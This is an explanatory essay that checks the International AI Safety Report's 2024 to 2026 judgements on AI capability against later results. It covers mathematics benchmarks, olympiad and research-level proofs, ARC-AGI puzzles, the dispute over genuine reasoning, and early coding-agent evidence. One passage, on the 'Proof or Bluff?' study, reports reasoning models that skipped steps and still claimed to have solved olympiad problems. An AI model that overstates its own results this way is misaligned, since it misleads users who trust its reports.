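# How the International AI Safety Report's Judgements of AI Capability Have Held Up, 2024 to 2026

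## What the International AI Safety Reports are and when each was written

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments called for it at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Its main publications so far are an interim report of May 2024, a first full edition of January 2025 and a second full edition of February 2026. They describe what the most advanced AI of the day can do, its risks, and how developers and governments might manage them.

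Some of the reports' statements about AI capability, called judgements from here on, have become outdated faster than others. Some described AI at a particular moment, some assessed the evidence for a particular danger, and a few looked ahead to 2026 or 2030. Enough time has passed since the interim report and the January 2025 edition to compare their judgements with what happened next. The comparison depends on who wrote the judgements, when the writers stopped taking in evidence, and which AI systems were available to them.

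### Mandate and authorship

Government representatives met leaders from universities, companies and civil society at Bletchley Park. The nations present, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a joint scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned the work, according to its page on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the series' original title. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, hosted the secretariat, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, helped run the project. Bengio works at Mila and the Université de Montréal and has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

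Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members to an Expert Advisory Panel. Some governments chose officials or scientific advisers. Britain's first nominee was Angela McLean, its Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Others chose researchers, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined the panel for the January 2025 edition. The number of countries had fallen to 29 by the second full edition, according to the chair's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The United States had a nominee for both earlier publications but is not among the countries named in the edition itself (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

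The panel advises on the reports but does not write them. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), explains that panel members first helped to shape its scope and later commented on the full draft, while the independent writers collectively kept "full discretion" over the content. The same rule has applied to both full editions. The chair and the secretariat tried to bring the panel to agreement, and a member who still objected could have the objection printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so in the interim report. He found the general tone too negative and asked for later reports to cover human rights assessments and the effects of generative AI on society.

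The writers came mostly from universities and research institutes. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the computing power and data behind AI models, supplied at least one writer to each of the three main publications. The senior advisers for the January 2025 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Bengio took no input from private companies for the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, although the writers did cite company research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers of the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition.

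All three publications carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any particular writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. The chair nevertheless bears final responsibility for the text. A judgement in these reports is therefore best read as one that a large and divided group was prepared to publish together, and it may differ considerably from what any one member would have written alone.

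### Editions, dates and writing cut-offs

Each main publication came out shortly before an international summit: the interim report before Seoul in May 2024, the January 2025 edition before Paris in February 2025, and the 2026 edition before the summit in India in February 2026. The 2026 edition was published on 3 February, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). The team also issued two shorter Key Updates between the full editions. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and was published on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

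| Publication | Date | Experts | Writing cut-off | Advanced systems named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | None given | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Ultra |
| January 2025 edition | January 2025 | 96 | 5 December 2024 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | – | – | – |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | – | – | – |
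| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | Before December 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |

The writing cut-off, the last day on which new evidence could enter an edition's main text, matters more than the date on the cover. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the January 2025 edition, gives 5 December 2024 as the end of its writing period. OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, between that date and publication, so Bengio could report them only in a separate chair's note at the front. The 2026 edition has a similar gap of about two months between cut-off and publication. The interim report gives no cut-off, but it cites a May 2024 preprint on AI-powered autonomous weapons, so at least some evidence was added in the last weeks before publication. That report took about six months from commission to release.

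The interim report covers only AI at least as capable as "today's most advanced" systems, and gives the three in our table, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, as examples. The January 2025 edition has two overlapping lists. One gives examples of the most advanced general-purpose AI, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The other lists the most powerful language models, including o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Hunyuan-Large, from the Chinese company Tencent. The systems we list for the 2026 edition come from a longer table in that report, which also includes Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.

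The 2026 edition appears to be the newest publication in the series as of October 2026. The series is separate from the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also chairs, jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. That panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel covers the economy, human rights, culture and child safety as well as the science of AI. Bengio gave its existence as one reason for narrowing the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That edition dropped the earlier treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment but kept the capability chapters. All three main publications list which tasks most experts agree current AI can and cannot perform.

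### Snapshots without policy advice

The interim report and the January 2025 edition both describe themselves as a snapshot of the current scientific understanding of general-purpose AI. Both say that the research is still in a period of scientific discovery, and warn that in many cases they offer no confident view. They also aim to record disagreements among experts. For example, both leave open the possibility of future progress at any pace from slow to extremely rapid.

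The writers committed to using high-quality sources but did not require peer review, because the field moves too fast for it. They judged a source's quality by whether it made an original contribution, treated the existing literature and possible objections fairly, explained its methods and limitations clearly, and had influenced the scientific community. Much of the evidence on what AI can do comes from the companies that build it. The reference list of Bengio's interim report uses an asterisk to mark anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half of its authors at AI companies.

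None of the three publications recommends policies. Their stated purpose is to inform policymakers, who must decide for themselves how to weigh opportunities against risks and how much caution to show where the evidence is ambiguous. The 2026 edition describes the future more fully than its predecessors. It adds forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects predictions, and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

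### The technical terms

General-purpose AI is a broader and less demanding category than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A chatbot counts as general-purpose because it can translate, summarise and write computer code. AlphaFold 3 also counts because researchers can use it for many purposes within structural biology. The reports don't cover narrow AI, which is built for one task, such as playing chess. Each edition concentrates on the most advanced AI available at the time, so "current general-purpose AI" refers to different systems in different editions. A statement from May 2024 about what current AI cannot do refers to GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries.

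The reports distinguish an AI model, the trained mathematical core, from an AI system, the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combined the model GPT-4 with a chat interface and other components. Developers can also surround a model with *scaffolding*, software that breaks a large task into pieces, stores notes or gives the model access to tools. Scaffolding can let a model complete work it could not do alone, without changing the model itself.

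The interim report points out that researchers never observe a capability directly. They observe what a system does under particular conditions, and from many such observations they form an impression of what it can do. Users have often found better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, for example by telling it to think step by step. This makes it harder to show that AI cannot do something than to show that it can. A few well-documented successes can show that a system is able to do a task, though not that it does so reliably, whereas repeated failures may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt or tools.

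Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, on which researchers score AI systems. Using the same tasks each time makes it easy to compare systems and track progress. However, the test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and a high score on well-defined questions may overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues call this second problem the "evaluation gap".

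An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks to achieve a goal with little or no human oversight. It might browse the web, write and run code, or send e-mails, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. The interim report's example was AutoGPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to split a task into sub-tasks and hand them to copies of itself. The 2026 edition's examples included commercial products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code.

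Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict parts of an enormous quantity of text, images or other data. A language model might see the first 500 words of an encyclopaedia article and have to predict the next word. Its predictions are random at first. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, and the predictions improve over billions of examples. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples or rewarding it for good answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in these stages, and developers have raised it steeply from one generation of models to the next. The interim report says pre-training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The January 2025 edition puts the number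 of chips in the tens of thousands, and the 2026 edition puts it in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an answer. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in training. Reasoning models added a second way, which is to use more computation during inference. Such a model writes out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers, and developers train it to do this well. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then invented a justification for each line. The reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues before settling on a coffee bean.

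Inference scaling means letting a model compute for longer on each answer to improve it. This makes each answer slower and more expensive, but it has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science, where a model can work through a problem in steps. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, four months after the interim report and less than three months before the cut-off for Bengio's January 2025 edition. The edition's writers could describe the new method but had very little experience of how much it would improve models.

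## Mathematics and reasoning

The interim report, published before the first reasoning models, made four judgements on mathematics and reasoning. It said most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could solve textbook mathematics and science problems, and that it could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas". It also reported a "general consensus" that AI fell short of human-level reasoning. Finally, it said that the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current models, in principle had "fundamental limitations" in compositional reasoning, which means combining small inferences into longer ones. The report considered it unclear how much this mattered in practice.

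The January 2025 edition revised most of these judgements. It said AI could solve textbook problems "at up to a graduate level". It removed coming up with novel ideas from the list of things AI could not do, and added carrying out long projects independently. Eight months earlier, the report had described a consensus on reasoning. The new edition said expert opinion was mixed, with some researchers holding that these systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning".

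A fair score has to separate judgements that were *wrong when written*, because they contradicted evidence already public at the writing cut-off, from those that were *overtaken*, meaning they were defensible at the time but a later result made them false. A judgement is *standing* if the evidence of late 2026 still supports it, and *undecidable* if it is too vague, or concerns something too poorly measured, to assess. In the tables of verdicts, the date is when a later result overtook the judgement or, if none has, the latest date for which the verdict holds.

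### Textbook problems and olympiad problems

The interim report's main evidence on mathematics was MATH, a benchmark of word problems that range from primary-school exercises to problems that winners of international competitions find hard. AI systems scored around 5% on MATH when it appeared in 2021, and GPT-4 reached 42.5% two years later. Researchers then raised the same model's score to 84.3% by finding better ways to use it, which brought it close to the score of expert human testers. The January 2025 edition added o1's score of 94.8%, which matched that of an olympiad gold medallist.

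The judgement that AI could solve textbook problems was therefore right, and if anything modest. It was also safe, because it set only a minimum and would stay true however much AI improved. It could mislead only readers who took it for a limit, a reading that the later phrase "up to a graduate level" somewhat encourages. The evidence for that phrase came largely from science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions that people without a doctorate in the field cannot answer even with internet access, the best score rose from 33% for GPT-4 to 70% for an early version of o1 in September 2024, which is about what people with the relevant doctorate score.

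MATH and GPQA score only the final answer, which a model can get right with a bad argument. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, requires proofs. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each of the six problems is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

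In July 2024, two months after the interim report, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They earned 28 points, one short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Two mathematicians with long olympiad experience, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. Unlike contestants, the systems had people translate the problems for them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof could take up to three days on a problem. AlphaGeometry 2 only does geometry, so the result was little evidence of what general-purpose AI could do. The January 2025 edition cited the result in half a sentence, as evidence that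 AI can solve problems whose solutions it has not memorised.

General-purpose models were still poor at proofs in the spring of 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading reasoning models the problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest and had experts grade the answers. All but one of the models earned less than 5% of the points. Some of these models did very well on contests that require only a numerical answer, but on the Olympiad problems they skipped steps, assumed what they needed to prove and still claimed to have solved the problems.

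Four months later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's work, so its gold is the company's own claim, although it published the proofs. Claims of perfect scores in 2026 add little to the case against the interim report, because the officially graded gold had already shown that a general-purpose system could reason at the level of the best students.

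### Research mathematics

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, and somebody always knows the solution. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath to test harder material. Mathematicians wrote unpublished problems for it, each with an answer that a program can check. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved as many as 2%. Epoch AI later ran its own test on the public version of o3 and got about 10%, which is a reason to be cautious about scores that only a developer has reported.

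Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath, was released in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The later score is on a different set of problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI issued in June 2026 in an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but errors on that scale cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

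These problems had known answers. Unsolved problems are a stronger test, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems produced proofs for two of the most famous.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an internal AI system's proof that blow-up can happen. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster, while the total energy stays finite.

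The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after rumours that other people had settled two Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for some 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. An earlier, smaller run of nearly 100 agents over 50 hours had dealt with the Euler equations, a related system for fluids.

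The Clay Institute poses the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof. In its example, a smooth outside force drives the fluid, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported that many mathematicians regard the case with no outside force as the real problem. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of that case in a 79-page paper written with the help of AI. Their argument depends on a large numerical calculation that they had not released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

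OpenAI's own proof is better supported. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result and that, if the proof held up, it was by a significant margin the most important an AI model had found. By 22 September, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but found it very hard to read.

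Many smaller results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The total is therefore a poor measure of discovery, because it mixes results that a computer has verified with results that still need careful checking.

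One of the manuscripts concerned a region in which the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. Six weeks later another AI-assisted proof settled a far larger question about those zeros, the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function begins as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s, which have two parts and can be pictured as points on a map. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros lie on a single line, where the first part of s is exactly one half. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers below x differs from the standard estimate. If Riemann was right, the error grows no faster than about √x · log x, which is as small as it can be. Computers had confirmed the pattern for trillions of zeros, but they could not check them all because there are infinitely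 many.

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, the same day as the Navier–Stokes paper. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read.

A Lean check confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explained. The specialists who certified the proof a day later checked this, and they report in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, the community's shared library of checked mathematics, which experts had vetted. Two independent tools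 confirmed the match. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two whose designers have proved, relative to set theory, that the checkers cannot accept a false proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). That rules out an unproven assumption hidden in the 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The verified proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions.

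The Clay Institute still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it cannot award a prize for either proof before late 2028. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The "Unsolved" listing is therefore not evidence that the institute doubts the mathematics.

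### What "entirely novel" could mean

These results make the interim report's judgement on "entirely novel complex ideas" look badly out of date. Whether they refute it depends on the meaning of that phrase, which the report does not define. The report is also inconsistent, because its summary list says without qualification that AI cannot produce such ideas, while the fuller discussion says only that models' ability to synthesise entirely new concepts "appears to be limited".

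There was already some evidence against this judgement. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposed short programs, another program scored them, and the best ones went back to the model for improvement. Months before the interim report, FunSearch found larger "cap sets", collections of points with no three in a line, than mathematicians had known. This was new mathematics, but it took a vast number of attempts at a question that people had posed and programmed. Few would call the result a complex idea, so the judgement was defensible in May 2024.

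It is also easy to claim novelty by mistake. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions that he didn't know about. The model had done a useful literature search but had not discovered any new solutions.

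A dispute in biology raises a similar question. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, people who were talking to the model may already have known about the system, even if it was new to most of the world. The episode is weak evidence for AI originality, at least until someone establishes what Claude had seen.

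OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises the same worry in a milder form. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The field was also closing in on an answer. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. None of this affects the proof's validity, and no mathematician had completed one. But it's hard to say how much of the thinking behind it was new, because, as the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard told NPR, it is "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the text. Maynard was one of 25 Fields medallists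 who signed a statement that month about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

The Riemann proof is a better test because a mathematician saw its ideas develop. By Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He added in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". In a statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the Lean community looks forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

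Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he is the only witness to who thought of what. Outsiders have thoroughly checked the proof but not the division of credit. Still, it would be odd to invent an account that gives most of the credit for a historic result to somebody else. He also admits that he can't yet explain the argument, which fits the claim that he did not devise all of it.

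Hardly any human idea would count as "entirely" novel if that meant owing nothing to earlier human work. Mathematicians usually credit someone with a new idea when that person supplies an essential step that others had looked for and missed. By that standard, AI had developed novel and complex ideas by November 2026, in partnership with a human who chose the direction. There is no comparable case of an AI system choosing an important question itself and inventing a theory to answer it.

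### Abstract reasoning puzzles

The sceptics whom Bengio cited in the interim report thought deep learning lacked several abilities that intelligence requires, including the ability to abstract from limited data. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test roughly this ability. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape, or to move objects until they touch a wall. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

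Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% in its standard setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, at a correspondingly higher price. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, published the figures in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Bengio admitted in his chair's note that he was among the experts who had until recently thought such a result out of reach. ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmarks, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model had scored 97.5% on the first version by July 2026.

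The second version, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle or makes a rule depend on context. People can still solve the puzzles. The publicly released o3 scored under 3%, despite o3's success on the first version. Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system less than a year later.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and must discover by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Humans can solve every environment. The best of the leading models scored 0.50% at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 98% on the first version, got 0.37% on the third. These two scores support the sceptics better than any other pair of results, because near-perfect performance on one test of abstraction was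 almost no help in predicting performance on another.

The gap then narrowed within six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra was tested on 3 September with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time. A long game produces a lot of text, so a player has to decide which observations to keep, shorten or discard. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models and does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

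Astra's 62.7% and Opus 5's 30.16% are the right scores for comparing the two models. The interim report, however, judged general-purpose AI as a whole, and its definitions included systems as well as models. People who play the games may also use whatever memory they have. The 99.9% score is therefore a legitimate measure of what AI can do at its best. It also suggests that a good part of Astra's difficulty on the Standard harness lay in keeping track of what it had seen rather than in working out the rules.

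### The dispute over genuine reasoning

High scores have not ended the argument about whether AI reasons in any deep sense. The best early evidence that it does not came from making small changes to easy problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic questions. In one, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five are a little smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by 17.5% even for an early version of o1. The researchers also found that errors rose faster with the number of steps than they would if the risk of error per step were constant. They suspected that the models were imitating the look of arguments in their training data. The January 2025 edition's remark about "genuine logical reasoning" refers to this work.

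Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argued this further in *The Illusion of Thinking* by giving reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of discs, even when the researchers gave the models the method. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that a stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs require 32,767, more than the models had room to write out. When he asked the models for a program that would generate the moves, they produced one. He also pointed out that some of the other puzzles in the study had no solution. His objections greatly weaken the original claim, though a careful person given the method would perhaps have noticed these problems and said so.

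The interim report's point about the Transformer belongs to the same dispute, and some theorems bear on it. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. To find a person's grandparent from a list of who is whose parent, for example, it must look up the person's parent and then look up that parent's parent. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single layer must sometimes fail at this when there are enough people, because it can't carry enough information from the first lookup to the second. Some failures are certain once H(d + 1)p is smaller than n log n, where n is the number of people, H is the number of "attention heads" (parts of the layer that look things up in parallel), d is the length of the list of numbers that represents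 each word, and p is the number of bits in each of those numbers.

With a chain of thought, the model can avoid this limit by writing down the name of the parent, reading it back and doing the second lookup as a separate step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Transformer of fixed depth that can write T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. The limits on models that must answer at once are therefore much looser when a model can write out its working, though the number of steps can grow large. The interim report rightly called the practical importance of these limits unclear, and four months later o1's performance showed that it was small, at least in mathematics.

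Critics who accept all this can still say that success on benchmarks isn't understanding. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The critics have a point that AI capability is uneven, since scores collapsed from one ARC-AGI version to the next.

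Memorisation no longer plausibly explains the mathematical results, because a model cannot have memorised the solution to a new olympiad problem or a proof that did not yet exist. The January 2025 edition had already noted that a model showing signs of memorisation may also use more advanced processes. The remaining dispute is largely about what counts as "genuine" reasoning. Benchmark scores cannot settle it if the word describes how a system arrives at its answers. If it describes what a system can reliably work out, the sceptics' case has become much narrower since 2024 and now rests on failures in unfamiliar situations and lapses in common sense.

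Both camps can also claim to have been right about how AI would improve. The sceptics in the interim report thought that overcoming the shortcomings might require conceptual breakthroughs beyond larger training runs, and that these could take many years. The method behind reasoning models did turn out to matter, and it involved more than larger training runs. But it arrived in months and built on the language models that the sceptics thought inadequate.

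### Verdicts

| Judgement | Made in | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can solve textbook mathematics problems | Interim report | Standing | December 2026 |
| It can do so "at up to a graduate level" | January 2025 edition | Standing as a minimum, overtaken as a limit | September 2026 |
| AI cannot develop "entirely novel complex ideas" | Interim report | Overtaken | 21 November 2026 |
| AI falls short of human-level reasoning | Interim report | Overtaken for competition mathematics, undecidable in general | July 2025 for mathematics |
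| Transformers have limits in principle, of unclear practical weight | Interim report | Standing | December 2026 |
| Experts disagree over whether AI performs genuine logical reasoning | January 2025 edition | Standing | December 2026 |

The date for novel ideas is debatable. One could choose 8 September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, because its agents needed less mathematical guidance than Claude did. But 21 November is safer, because by then independent specialists had certified the Riemann proof and the mathematician behind it had identified essential steps that came from the AI. If "entirely" is read to mean without human direction, the judgement is undecidable.

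Whether AI has reached "human-level reasoning" has no single answer, because human reasoning involves many skills. The officially graded gold result at the 2025 olympiad is enough to settle the question for competition mathematics. For reasoning in general, the interim report offered no test that would show when AI had reached the human level, and the 2026 ARC-AGI scores show how much the answer can depend on the choice of test and on the software around the model.

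## Coding agents and long tasks

In programming, as in mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can give a model thousands of coding problems and reward it whenever its program passes the tests. Progress in programming has also been fast, and several of the reports' judgements about code became outdated within months.

The interim report listed "assisting programmers and writing short computer programs" among the things most experts agreed AI could do. Bengio wrote that agents could carry out many simple tasks alone but struggled with complex ones and were "particularly unreliable" at tasks with many steps. The report added that agents were improving quickly. Within a few months, accuracy had risen 2.2-fold on a demanding benchmark of general problem-solving and 7.1-fold on one of software engineering, compared with strong baselines that used GPT-4.

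The January 2025 edition raised the first judgement, saying that AI could now perform "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks". It kept the second almost word for word but made it more concrete. Agents could write short snippets of code but had trouble with entire code libraries, and most experts agreed that AI could not independently carry out long projects, "such as multi-day programming or research projects". Bengio drew partly on an evaluation with 77 tasks, which ranged from exploiting simple flaws in websites to training machine-learning models. The best models completed nearly 40% of them, about as many as people did with 30 minutes per task. o1 made some progress on two of seven much harder AI research tasks but completed none.

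### SWE-bench and its retirement

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in October 2023, became the best-known test of software agents. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an *issue*, a user's bug report or feature request, that a programmer later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to find and change the relevant files. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these failed before the programmer's fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if it passes every test.

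When SWE-bench launched, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its problems. The interim report's 7.1-fold gain almost certainly refers to this benchmark, which would put the improved score at about 14%. An agent at that level still fails about six times out of seven, so it was fair in May 2024 to call agents fast-improving but unreliable.

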